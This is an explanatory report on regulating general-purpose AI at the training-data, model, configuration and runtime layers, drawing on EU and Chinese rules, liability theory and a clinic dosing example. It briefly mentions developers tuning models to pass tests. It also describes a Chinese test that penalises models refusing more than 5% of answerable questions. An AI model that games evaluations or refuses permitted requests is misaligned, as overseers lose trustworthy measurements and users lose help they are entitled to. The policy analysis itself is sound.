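# Regulating General-Purpose AI by Layer, from Training Data to Runtime

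## What are the layers of a general-purpose AI system, and who controls them?

General-purpose AI is software that can do many different tasks, such as writing text, producing images, answering questions and operating a computer. It is built around a general-purpose model, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a company produces by training on an enormous body of text, images and other data. Other companies build products on the model, and hospitals, banks, schools and individuals use those products. A government that wants to prevent harm can set rules for the data, the model, the way a company sets the model up for a product, or the product while it runs. Policy researchers disagree about which of these rules anyone can check and enforce. Some would regulate mainly near the point of use and leave training data largely alone. Others hold that a company must deal with certain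 dangers before it releases its model to anyone else.

The question of what the layers are and who controls them rarely came up with older AI. A clinic that wanted to predict which patients would miss their appointments would collect its past records, mark each appointment as kept or missed, and train a model that could make only that prediction. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes such task-specific systems as ones where the training data express the task and the developer and customer often work together, so both can foresee most of the possible harms. Every new task needed a new labelled dataset and a new model. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) gives the example of a model that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre but did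 significantly worse on similar scans from another. An inspector who read a task-specific system's dataset would learn a good deal about what the system was for and where it might fail.

The data and task used to train a general-purpose model don't tie it to a particular use. Developers train a language model largely by having it predict missing words in all sorts of text. The same model can then write children's stories, draft legal documents or screen job applicants. Wang and colleagues point out that the developer need not know about any of these uses, and that a company tuning the model for one of them need not know how the developer built it.

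### How a system comes to exist

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers and data workers first collect raw data, much of it from the internet. They then remove duplicates, filter out some harmful content and convert the rest into a form a model can learn from.

The next stage is pre-training, the large training run. The model works through billions or trillions of examples, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly each time the model predicts wrongly. A run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but does not reliably behave as developers want. In post-training, developers may train the base model further on chosen examples from one field, or reward it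 for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. They alternate this tuning with tests until the results meet their specification. Post-training needs less computing power than pre-training but a lot of human labour.

Once the weights are finished, at least for the time being, somebody has to turn them into a product by adding an interface, filters, access to the web or to company records, and software that lets the model plan and use tools. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with other components. The company that builds the system may not be the one that trained the model.

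When a model is in use, it answers each question using its weights, ordinarily without changing them. But developers collect feedback and update the model, often by further tuning, so the model that answers a customer in June may differ from the one the customer tested in January.

### The four layers

For legal purposes, it helps to group these stages by what a rule could apply to. The first layer is **training data**, which is everything a model learns from, both in the large training run and in later tuning. The **model** layer consists of the trained weights and the capabilities and tendencies they carry into every product. **Deployment configuration** covers what someone sets before use: the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), connected tools and documents, permissions, filters, and who gets access. **Runtime control** is monitoring or intervention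 while the system is in use, such as logging, filtering, approving actions, and shutting the system down.

Configuration and runtime control often involve the same component but happen at different times. Installing a filter for questions about medicines is configuration, and when the filter stops a particular message, that is runtime control. Giving the system permission to write in a calendar is configuration, while a receptionist who approves each booking before it goes through is exercising runtime control. The distinction matters to inspectors, who can read a configuration before anyone uses the system but can learn what happened at runtime only if somebody kept records.

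The border between configuration and model is fairly sharp. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) ranks the common ways of customising a model from light to heavy. At the light end, a company writes prompts, adjusts a setting such as "temperature" (how varied the answers are), or has the model consult a set of documents. None of these methods changes the model's weights, but fine-tuning does, because it trains the model further on new data. At the heavy end is distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

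The data and model layers are harder to separate because all tuning uses data. Rules on training data cover what goes into the model, while rules on the model cover how it behaves after training, whatever the cause.

The layers involve four roles. The *developer* trains the general-purpose model. A *downstream developer* modifies that model or builds a product on it. The *deployer* puts the product to use under its own authority, and the *user* types the question. One organisation can hold several roles at once.

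| Layer | Who can see it | Who can change it | How long a change takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer; a downstream developer sees its own tuning data | The same parties, each for its own data | Weeks or months if pre-training must run again; less for tuning |
| Model | The developer; anyone, if the weights are open | The developer; a downstream developer that can fine-tune | Hours for a small tuning run, months for a new model |
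| Deployment configuration | The downstream developer and, in part, the deployer | The same two parties | Minutes to edit, longer to test |
| Runtime control | The deployer and whichever company hosts the system | The same parties | Seconds to block a message or stop the system |

The shorter times are rough orders of magnitude, and careful testing can take far longer than the change itself.

Outsiders see much less than the table might suggest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of public disclosure. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before. Part of that fall may come from new indicators and newly added companies, but most of the companies scored in both years also declined. Companies disclosed least about training data and computing power at one end of the chain, and about use and impact after release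 at the other. IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, which suggests that secrecy is partly a choice. The index measures only what companies publish, and a regulator with legal powers could demand more.

A deployer may notice a fault in an AI system but be unable to fix it. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024), a study of China's rules for generative AI, describes deployers as lacking access to the model and its training data, as well as the technical means to alter a system that malfunctions or infringes users' rights. If the model's weights are open, a deployer can run and modify it on its own machines, but the developer can no longer monitor it and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, cannot recall it.

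### A clinic's assistant

Suppose a clinic offers its patients an assistant that answers health questions and books appointments. The clinic bought it from a health-software firm, which pays a large AI company for access to a general-purpose model. The AI company is the developer, the software firm is the downstream developer, the clinic is the deployer, and the patients are the users. The firm tuned the model lightly on sample conversations, wrote the system prompt, and connected the assistant to the clinic's calendar and a folder of patient leaflets. The clinic fills the folder, decides what the assistant may do in the calendar, and keeps the logs.

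A father asks how much liquid paracetamol to give a child who weighs 12 kilograms. At 15 milligrams per kilogram, the child needs 180 milligrams. The assistant answers "7.5 millilitres", which is correct for a syrup with 120 milligrams per 5 millilitres. The father's bottle holds a stronger syrup, with 250 milligrams per 5 millilitres, so the child would get 375 milligrams, about twice the intended dose.

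The problem may have begun in the training data, if they contain many pages about the weaker syrup and few that warn that the two syrups differ in strength. The developer could add better material, which might improve every product built on the next model. But the clinic could wait months for that model, and nobody could promise that the new material would correct this answer.

The fault may instead lie in the model's tendency to answer immediately, where a pharmacist would ask to see the bottle. The developer can tune the model to ask about strength first, test it on several hundred dosing questions and release an update. The software firm might do the same for its own tuned version. Changing the shared model also affects many other products, including some that worked well before and might now behave differently.

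Fixes to the configuration are quicker. The system prompt may not mention medicines, or the folder may hold an old leaflet. Hacker and Holweg describe a similar case in industry, where an assistant uses outdated maintenance documents and its errors endanger workers. The firm can instruct the assistant never to state a volume without the strength on the label, and the clinic can replace the leaflet the same afternoon, but neither fix protects patients at a clinic that uses a rival product.

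At runtime, a filter could detect a dose in the draft answer and hold the answer for a nurse to check. The clinic could also search its logs for other parents who received the same advice and phone them. Fixes to earlier layers don't help people who have already been told the wrong dose.

The party that can fix a fault fastest may not be the one that caused it. A clinic can use a filter to compensate for a gap in the developer's data, and a developer can train a model to ask questions that a careless system prompt left out. Lawmakers have to decide whether to place the duty on the party that caused the error or on whoever can best stop it.

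Finding the source of a fault is itself difficult. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) describes this difficulty using an older term, the "many hands" problem, in which many people contribute to an outcome and it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping an unmodified copy of the base model and testing it with the same question. If the base model behaves properly under standard conditions, they argue, it is reasonable to attribute the fault to the customisation or to the setting in which the deployer used the model. The developer would then generally escape liability, unless it had failed to give adequate instructions or to warn of a known limitation.

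The replay helps locate the error, but a single correct reply from the base model proves little because, as Hacker and Holweg stress, answers vary with small changes of wording. The replay also does not settle who should have prevented the error. If the base model also says "7.5 millilitres", its developer can argue that no one should have let it advise parents on doses without further instructions.

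Wang and colleagues are more doubtful that anyone can separate the contributions. American product liability law generally holds a component supplier liable only if the component itself was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product. That rule depends on the component remaining distinct inside the finished product, but a company that fine-tunes a model changes the component it bought. The difficulty is limited in the clinic's case, because the firm can remove the prompt and the leaflets one at a time and see what changes. The effect of its fine-tuning is harder to isolate, and the comparison depends on the developer keeping the older version available.

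### Three ways of dividing a system

The four layers are a working division, and published schemes divide the system differently, some by technical part. Hacker and Holweg name three components that govern a model's behaviour: its architecture and settings, its training and validation, and the prompts and context it receives. EU law makes a coarser technical distinction between models and the systems that contain them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) stresses that the duties for each are distinct and that complying with one set does not replace complying with the other.

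Other schemes divide by actor. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators (who embed a model in a product and set its intended use) and deployers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides by time, into six stages.

The choice affects who carries a duty. The health-software firm, for example, is both a fine-tuner and an integrator in Teichmann's scheme. If a law attaches duties to "the model", the firm's duties depend on whether its light tuning gave it a model of its own. Under the European Commission's guidelines, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports them, it did not unless the tuning used more than one-third of the computing power of the original training. The firm would still be the provider of the assistant as a system. A law organised by time might require tests only before release, in which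 case the firm could change the system prompt three months later without triggering any duty.

Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) criticizes the EU's AI Act for departing from industry usage. The Act calls developers "providers", the companies that the industry calls deployers "downstream providers", and users "deployers". A duty on "deployers" could therefore fall on a software firm in one text and on the clinic using its product in another.

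### An early proposal for layered rules

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act dealt mainly with particular uses of AI. The Act still sorts systems by use. The Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels of risk, from banned practices to uses with little or no risk, with examples such as software that sorts job applications. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. A model without a fixed purpose had no obvious place among the four levels. EU governments, in the Council, favoured bringing all general-purpose systems under the Act.

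In *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models*, Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) objected that such a rule would require ChatGPT's developer to anticipate and reduce every risk to health, safety and fundamental rights in every possible high-risk use. They thought this unrealistic, and wanted the duties to fall on those who use a model for a specific high-risk purpose, such as scoring résumés. They also feared that heavy duties on every model would harm competition by favouring the few companies able to afford them.

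Their alternative had three layers of obligations, rather than layers of the system itself. Minimum standards would apply to all large generative models. High-risk rules would apply only to concrete high-risk uses of a model. A further set of rules would make companies along the chain cooperate, because the company with the duty often lacks the information it needs to comply. For example, a clinic cannot assess the risk of dosing errors well if the developer keeps its test results secret. Hacker and colleagues looked to pre-trial discovery in American courts, where parties must disclose evidence to each other, as a model for weighing access to such information against trade secrets when companies disagree.

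Hacker and colleagues focused their proposal on how AI is used, but made an exception for training data. They wanted non-discrimination rules to bind developers when they collect and curate this data, because they thought this would prevent biased output most effectively. They made no similar exception for managing risk in general. When the European Parliament backed risk assessments for all foundation models in May 2023, Hacker (2023), in *Expert Testimony on Generative AI*, told a committee of the German parliament that this effectively classed every such model as high-risk, and that developers would spend heavily on dangers that might never materialise.

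The final Act partly adopted his position. All providers of general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties, but duties on evaluation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), incident reporting and cybersecurity apply only to models that pose "systemic risk". The reasoning of Hacker and colleagues holds up well for the father with the paracetamol, because the firm and the clinic know that parents will ask about doses, while the developer of a model with thousands of uses may not. It is less persuasive for a capability that is dangerous in almost any product, such as detailed help with making a biological weapon, because the developer can foresee the harm without knowing which products will use the model.

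## What makes a layer suitable for direct regulation?

Direct regulation, meaning a legal duty attached to a layer with a penalty for breach, makes sense only where inspectors can find out what companies did, there is enough agreement on what counts as a breach, and companies cannot easily move the work abroad. Otherwise, the law may fail even if it places the duty on the company best able to foresee the harm.

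The main alternative to direct regulation is to let victims sue after the harm occurs. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* compared the two approaches in the 1980s on four considerations: whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For example, lawsuits do little about a child's overdose if the parents never learn that an AI assistant caused it.

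A duty also has to work once enacted. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) ask whether anyone can observe compliance, which agency will enforce the rule, and whether the consequences are enough to deter violations. They stress that the certainty of punishment deters better than its severity, so a government may gain more from paying for monitoring than from raising fines.

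### Six tests

Six tests follow from this work and from research on tort law and computer hardware. First, the regulator must be able to observe the layer. An official can check fairly easily whether a shipment of chips crossed a border, but will struggle to learn whether a company's internal safety practices match its public promises. Second, the regulator must be able to measure a breach. If a rule requires an assistant to ask for the strength on the label before it states a volume, an inspector can test compliance with several hundred questions, but a duty to "be safe" is too vague to test this way.

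A layer is suitable for direct regulation only if an identifiable party controls it. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) audits what an organisation controls when it uses a model hosted by a vendor. The organisation fully controls its own case data but has no control over the model, which the vendor may update. It could not comply with a law that ordered it to correct the model's weights.

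Complying with the duty must also help prevent the harm. A clinic could publish a flawless list of its patient leaflets every month and still give parents the wrong dose. The duty must be hard for companies to avoid by moving, hiding or switching to an unregulated substitute, and somebody must be able to correct a fault in time. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) proposes similar conditions for automatic controls on AI agents: the software can observe the event before it happens, the decision rule is definite enough, the business can tolerate the interruption, and reviewing the event afterwards would be too late.

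Existing laws don't closely follow such tests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) scores how far several regimes, including those of the EU and China, reach each layer, from 0 for no provision to 3 for a specific, enforceable duty. Source data and the model each average 2.3, while the actions a system takes average 0.8. The book attributes this gap to the debate of 2016–2021, which was about data and models. A high score shows that a duty exists but doesn't show that it prevents harm.

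### Chips and cloud computing

Several of the tests are easiest to pass outside the four layers, at the level of computing power, or "compute". Developers need specialised chips to train a model, and hosts need them to run it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI.

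Compute is *detectable*, because a cluster of 20,000 high-end chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling and sits in a very large building. It is *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else, whereas anyone who has downloaded a published dataset can pass on a copy. It is *quantifiable*, because officials can count chips and rate them by operations per second. Its supply chain is also *concentrated*. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of advanced chips, and another, ASML, supplies all the extreme ultraviolet machines that leading factories use to print them.

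Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties. They rate data low on detectability and concentration and medium on the other two, and they rate trained models high only on concentration. These ratings are expert judgements about how easily a government could track or withhold each. Data's low ratings don't rule out requiring developers to document their data, because that rule doesn't require the government to control the supply of data.

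Officials cannot learn from hardware alone how people use it. A satellite image may show a data centre, but not which models run there. To find out, officials would need the owner to monitor its customers, report on them, and separate AI from the ordinary computing that most data centres also host. Chip controls can therefore hold back medical research as much as weapons development. Both chip controls and training-compute thresholds also assume that dangerous capabilities need a lot of compute, and more efficient methods could undermine that assumption. Sastry and colleagues expect compute controls to work less well on small deployments, because running a single copy of a finished model takes far less hardware than training it.

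Cloud providers, which rent computing power to others, are somewhat closer to use. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that these providers already measure each customer's consumption for billing and can cut a customer off immediately. The largest have their headquarters in the United States. A government could make them verify their customers' identities, as banks do, although a 2023 US order that moved in this direction was revoked after the change of administration. The idea belongs to an older legal debate. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) considered when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor chiefly profit from, but might be able to prevent.

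*Beyond Training* (2026) observes that the companies renting out training clusters also run finished models for customers, so identity checks and record-keeping could in principle extend to how models are used. But monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs. A cloud company could readily tell a regulator that the health-software firm rents its servers, but it would have to read a father's conversation to discover that the assistant gave him the wrong dose.

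### The least-cost avoider

Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that when several parties could each have prevented an accident, tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful injury) should hold liable the one that could have done so at the lowest cost. This is the principle of the "cheapest" or "least-cost" avoider. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would agree beforehand that the one with the cheapest precaution should take it. Because people can't negotiate over every possible accident in practice, a court should put the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, whether that is the injurer, the victim or a third party.

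The precaution must also be worth taking. Under a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, a person who fails to take a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. If a clinic faces a 1% yearly chance of an injury costing $1 million, PL is $10,000. Paying a nurse $6,000 a year to check doses would be worthwhile, assuming the checks prevent the injury.

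Now suppose that the software firm could instead write and test a better system prompt for $20,000, that the developer could re-tune the model for $300,000, and that every fix would work equally well. These figures are invented, but they show how the answer depends on the spread of the fault. Over the first year:

- If only this clinic has the problem, perhaps because of an old leaflet, the nurse is cheapest.
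- If all 20 of the firm's clinics have it, nurses would cost $120,000, and the firm should rewrite its prompt.
- If 1,000 clinics served by 50 such firms have it, nurses would cost $6 million and new prompts $1 million, so the developer's $300,000 is the lowest price.

It may be unclear which case applies when the first child falls ill. The fixes also won't work equally well, since the developer cannot see the bottle and a tired nurse may miss an error. Schäfer and Schönenberger apply the principle to accidents that one party can prevent alone. If the best result needs care from both the developer and the clinic, choosing only the one that can take care more cheaply leaves part of the problem unsolved.

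Legal scholars therefore disagree even in medicine. *Locating Liability for Medical AI* (Price and Cohen, 2023) argues that hospitals should be broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems, partly because medical AI performs differently from place to place. Liability would shift to a developer that withholds the information a hospital needs to adapt and monitor the tool. In the paracetamol case, the clinic would be the first to face liability unless the developer had kept its dosing tests secret.

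Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, objects that the doctor at the scene often looks like the cheapest avoider but has no real control over the risks built into the system. Segal would place liability on the party best able to observe and manage risk across the whole population of users, usually someone further upstream. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) likewise reports that economic analyses tend to favour greater liability for developers, especially as models become more autonomous or when developers know more than operators do. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would have manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries regardless of fault, partly because health insurers don't charge consumers more for using AI, so consumers have little financial incentive to avoid risky products.

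These proposals differ partly because some give more weight to control at the bedside, others to knowledge of the whole system, and others to the ability to insure. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* shows that the best rule also depends on whether records can distinguish an AI error from a patient's failure to follow advice and from the natural course of the disease. If the clinic's log, which the developer may have designed, contains the answer "7.5 millilitres" but no record of the father's bottle, a court will have trouble deciding whether he ignored a warning about strength.

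A legislature can also divide responsibility. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes Colorado's 2026 replacement for its AI Act, which splits fault between developers and deployers according to each one's share. The rule covers discrimination claims over consequential decisions, so it wouldn't decide the father's case. Courts can apportion fault like this after hearing the evidence, but a regulator has to name the responsible party for thousands of clinics at once, before anyone is hurt.

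### LawAI's seven stages

*Mapping AI Policy* divides the supply chain by actor rather than by technical layer and finds a different mix of strengths and weaknesses at each of seven stages.

| Actor | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and manufacturers | Few companies; governments can count and withhold chips | Controls hit good and bad uses alike and encourage substitutes |
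| Cloud providers | They already meter use and can cut off access at once | Monitoring may expose trade secrets; customers can move abroad |
| Data suppliers | Early fixes stop problems from spreading; privacy law offers a base | Offshore sources; no clear boundary around "data supplier" |
| Model developers | Fixes can reach many products; outside specialists can help with tests | No agreed meaning of "safe enough"; developers may tune models to pass tests |
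| Application deployers | Known setting and measurable harms; existing agencies often have powers | Gaps and overlaps between sectors; agencies may grow too close to industry |
| Enabling platforms, such as online shops and social networks | They can stop harms that need goods, workers or an audience | Billions of transactions; platforms often can't tell whether AI is involved |
| End users | The person choosing a harmful use can often avoid it cheaply | Liability comes after the harm; anonymous and foreign users are hard to reach |

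Google operates at several stages. It rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, trains models and sells applications. Enabling platforms, such as shops, fall outside the four layers, but a shop that refuses to sell a dangerous chemical may prevent a harm that every earlier safeguard missed.

The primer's seven design factors help lawmakers choose among the stages. They include enforcement, the least-cost avoider, and how much context it takes to recognise the harm. Child sexual abuse material is harmful in any setting, so an upstream restriction can work without knowledge of the particular use. A fabricated video may be satire or disinformation, depending on how people present and receive it. The paracetamol answer also depends on context.

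The remaining factors are whether a rule prevents harm or responds to it, whether it restricts attackers or strengthens defences, how it affects the concentration of power, and whether regulation is the right tool at all. These factors often conflict. For example, open-weight models spread power more widely but make it harder to keep dangerous capabilities from malicious users. Curl and Rozenshtein prefer stronger defences where possible and call the application stage one of the most promising targets, but they endorse no particular law. They rely mainly on argument and analogies with other industries, because many AI laws are too new to have produced results.

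### Preventing harm or responding to it

Preventive duties, such as licensing or testing before release, apply before anyone is hurt. Responsive duties include reporting incidents and taking down harmful content. Compensation through the courts responds to harm but also helps prevent it, since the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care. Prevention is more valuable when harm is fast or irreversible. But it requires officials to predict what will go wrong, which is difficult for a model with thousands of uses, and they may restrict a lot of harmless activity. Responsive duties let a government learn from experience, but people are hurt in the meantime.

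The threat of compensation also weakens when few victims sue. Schäfer and Schönenberger calculate that if only half of victims sue and win compensation, courts would have to double the damages to restore the incentive to take care. If only one family in five traced an overdose to the assistant and won, courts would have to multiply the damages by five. Raising damages doesn't help if the harm already exceeds everything the company owns, so liability alone is poor protection against a biological attack.

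Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that combining liability and regulation is generally better than relying on one, because regulators know too little about the risks and some injurers escape suit or cannot pay. Legal writers on advanced AI mostly differ over which to emphasise. Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence law, which has to govern much of AI development while preventive regulation remains weak. An analysis in Lawfare gives tort law a supporting role and treats administrative regulation as probably the better choice if only one could be used. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, favour different liability rules for different uses and harms. This approach suits cases as different as a dosing error and a weapon better than a single rule for all AI would.

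American free-speech law limits both approaches. Federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because their breadth could deter parody and satire. *Mapping AI Policy* warns of similar trouble upstream. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech, so a law restricting the collection or sale of data may face demanding review. Developers might also challenge a disclosure duty as compelled speech. A duty could pass all six tests and still fail in an American court. Because such limits vary by country, they are a separate check from the six questions a legislator can ask about any layer:

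| Test | Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Can a regulator see the layer or obtain reliable records of it? | Inspection powers, logs, access to the system |
| Measurement | Can an inspector tell compliance from breach? | A repeatable test or a document with fixed contents |
| Control | Can the law name a party that is able to change the layer? | Contracts and technical permissions |
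| Link to harm | Would compliance make the harm rarer or less severe? | Experiments and incident data |
| Avoidance | Is the duty hard to escape by moving, hiding or switching to a substitute? | Number of suppliers, options abroad |
| Correction | Can somebody fix a fault before it hurts many more people? | Time from discovery to repair, ability to recall |

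## What do laws on training data require, and can compliance be checked?

Laws on training data have four main aims: developers should obtain data lawfully, respect the privacy of the people the data describe, use data that represent the people a system will serve, and keep out illegal or dangerous material. A developer can meet one aim and fail another. For example, a hospital's archive might represent its patients very well, but the developer might hold it without their consent.

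The training data, or corpus, of a large language model is too big for an inspector to read in full to check compliance. At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, one person would need about 23,000 years to read a trillion words, and large developers train on many trillions. The inspector can instead draw a random sample, search by computer for particular items, or rely on the developer's records.

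A random sample measures common features of a corpus well but will usually miss rare ones. If 4% of a corpus is obscene, a sample of 4,000 documents will show that fairly precisely, however large the corpus is. If one document in a million explained how to make a nerve agent, a corpus of a billion documents would contain about a thousand of them, but a sample of 4,000 would miss them all more than 99% of the time. A computer search can find rare documents, but only if the inspector knows what to look for. Neither method shows whether a publisher agreed to the use of its books, because that agreement is in a contract outside the corpus.

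| Aim | What an outsider with full access could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful sourcing | Whether a particular book or website is in the corpus | Whether the developer had permission or a legal exception |
| Privacy | How often names, addresses and similar details appear | Whether the developer had a legal basis for using them |
| Representativeness | The shares of different languages, places and periods | What the right shares are for a model without a fixed use |
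| Illegal or dangerous material | Matches with lists of known material; how often a classifier raises a flag | New material, and harmless passages that are dangerous in combination |

Outsiders rarely have full access to training data. Most of the laws discussed here rely on developers to describe or test their own data, so outsiders usually check a document about the data rather than the data itself.

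### Two regimes in the EU

The EU's stricter rules are in Article 10 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks emergency patients. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the developer must manage the data used to train, adjust and test the system. That includes recording where the data came from and, for personal data, the original reason for collecting it. The developer must also check the data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or rights, take steps against those biases, and identify gaps in the data.

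The data must be relevant, representative enough, and as complete and error-free as possible for the system's intended purpose. In its non-binding summary, the Commission omits the qualification and calls for data "free of errors". The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. This requirement addresses failures like that of the brain tumour model that did badly on scans from a second medical centre. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

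An inspector could check much of this for a task-specific system. If a Finnish hospital buys software to rank its emergency patients, the inspector can compare the ages and illnesses in the training records with those of the hospital's patients. The comparison is much harder if the supplier built the software on a general-purpose model. The supplier can document its own tuning and test data but cannot see most of the data the model was trained on, which nobody assembled with Finnish emergency patients in mind.

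Developers of general-purpose models have separate, lighter data duties. Points (c) and (d) of Article 53(1), as set out on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, require every developer to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. Neither point requires the data to be representative or accurate. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but not from these two.

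The copyright policy must cover opt-outs. EU law generally lets companies copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner has opted out by reserving that right, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website. A newspaper can partly check compliance by posting such a notice and watching its server records for the developer's crawler, the program that collects web pages. But the newspaper has to know the crawler's name, and it can't detect a copy the developer got from someone else's dataset.

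### The public summary

The form of the summary is set by the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Developers must use the template, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* makes clear, and publish the summary by the time they put the model on the EU market. The main contents are:

- **Size.** The developer ticks one of three bands for each type of data. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion.
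- **Public datasets.** It names and links to each large one, meaning more than 3% of all the public data of that type that it used.
- **Private datasets.** For data licensed from rights holders, it gives only the types of content. It names other private datasets only if their use is already public knowledge.
- **Scraped data.** It names its crawlers, describes how they behave and when they collected data, and lists the top 10% of web domains by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.
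- **User and synthetic data.** It states whether it trained on its users' data or on the output of other AI models.
- **Processing.** It describes how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The template's middle band for text covers a ten-thousand-fold range. The template doesn't require the proportions of different sources or a list of individual works, so a novelist may learn that a developer scraped a particular website but not whether the developer used her novel. The Commission wanted to protect trade secrets, and the Act requires only a summary. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a domain missing from the list. The mandatory sections also leave out documents that a model uses at runtime but isn't trained on, such as the leaflets in the clinic's folder.

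The Commission's AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, and can order corrections. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Office will not check whether individual works were used to train a model, and the template gives readers little way to detect a summary that is complete and plausible but false.

The duty took effect for new models in August 2025, a year before the Office could enforce it, and large developers mostly ignored the template at first. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* looked at the documents accompanying new models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral in late 2025 and found nothing close to the required detail. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 for summaries from those three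 companies and from Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and found none.

Blankvoort and colleagues did find four summaries from smaller organisations, and a Microsoft document that resembled one. To grade them, they broke the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer had supplied a contact address. They scored each check 0, 0.5 or 1, gave more weight to important questions, and combined the results into marks for transparency and usefulness. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss public-interest model, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document scored 33% and 25%. It answered a question about training on public data by saying that Microsoft follows all relevant laws on personal information.

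By 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the same research group had found 39 summaries. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave them a typical grade of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly calls for them. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which of its many dated versions, so publishers could not tell which of their pages were included. Some did not name their crawlers, and a newspaper would need those names to block them. Others wrote that they "may" filter illegal content. xAI's section on illegal content did not mention child sexual abuse material.

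The AI Accountability Lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries. Another 46 models appear to need a summary but don't have one. Small developers, including Pleias and the Swiss group, get the best grades, while most of the largest companies get a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness. Fines seem to have persuaded companies to publish something, though the tally also grew partly because new models were released and the lab had searched for longer.

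Blankvoort and colleagues graded what developers wrote without examining the training data itself, so a false but well-written disclosure could score highly. One person did the scoring and a second verified it, which is weaker than two people scoring independently. Developers that use only licensed data, as Bria AI did, also have less to disclose. Bria AI received high marks for answering the questions that applied to it, but readers still learn little about the images it trained on.

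The AI Office can go beyond the published text. It sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. An employee who knows where the training data came from may help it more than a sample of the data would.

### China's sampling tests

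China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies serving the Chinese public to use data and models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. Companies must also take steps to make their data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. These duties are broad, but a technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, turns parts of them into numerical tests that inspectors can apply. A national standard that builds on it took effect in November 2025.

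Under TC260-003, a company assesses each source before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company must not collect it, and it checks again after collection. It then tests the assembled corpus and the finished model:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
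| Corpus, checked by keywords or classifiers | 10% of the corpus | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

A model's answers must pass the tests separately when checked by human reviewers, by keyword searches and by classifiers. The test in the last row discourages companies from passing the other tests with a model that refuses almost everything.

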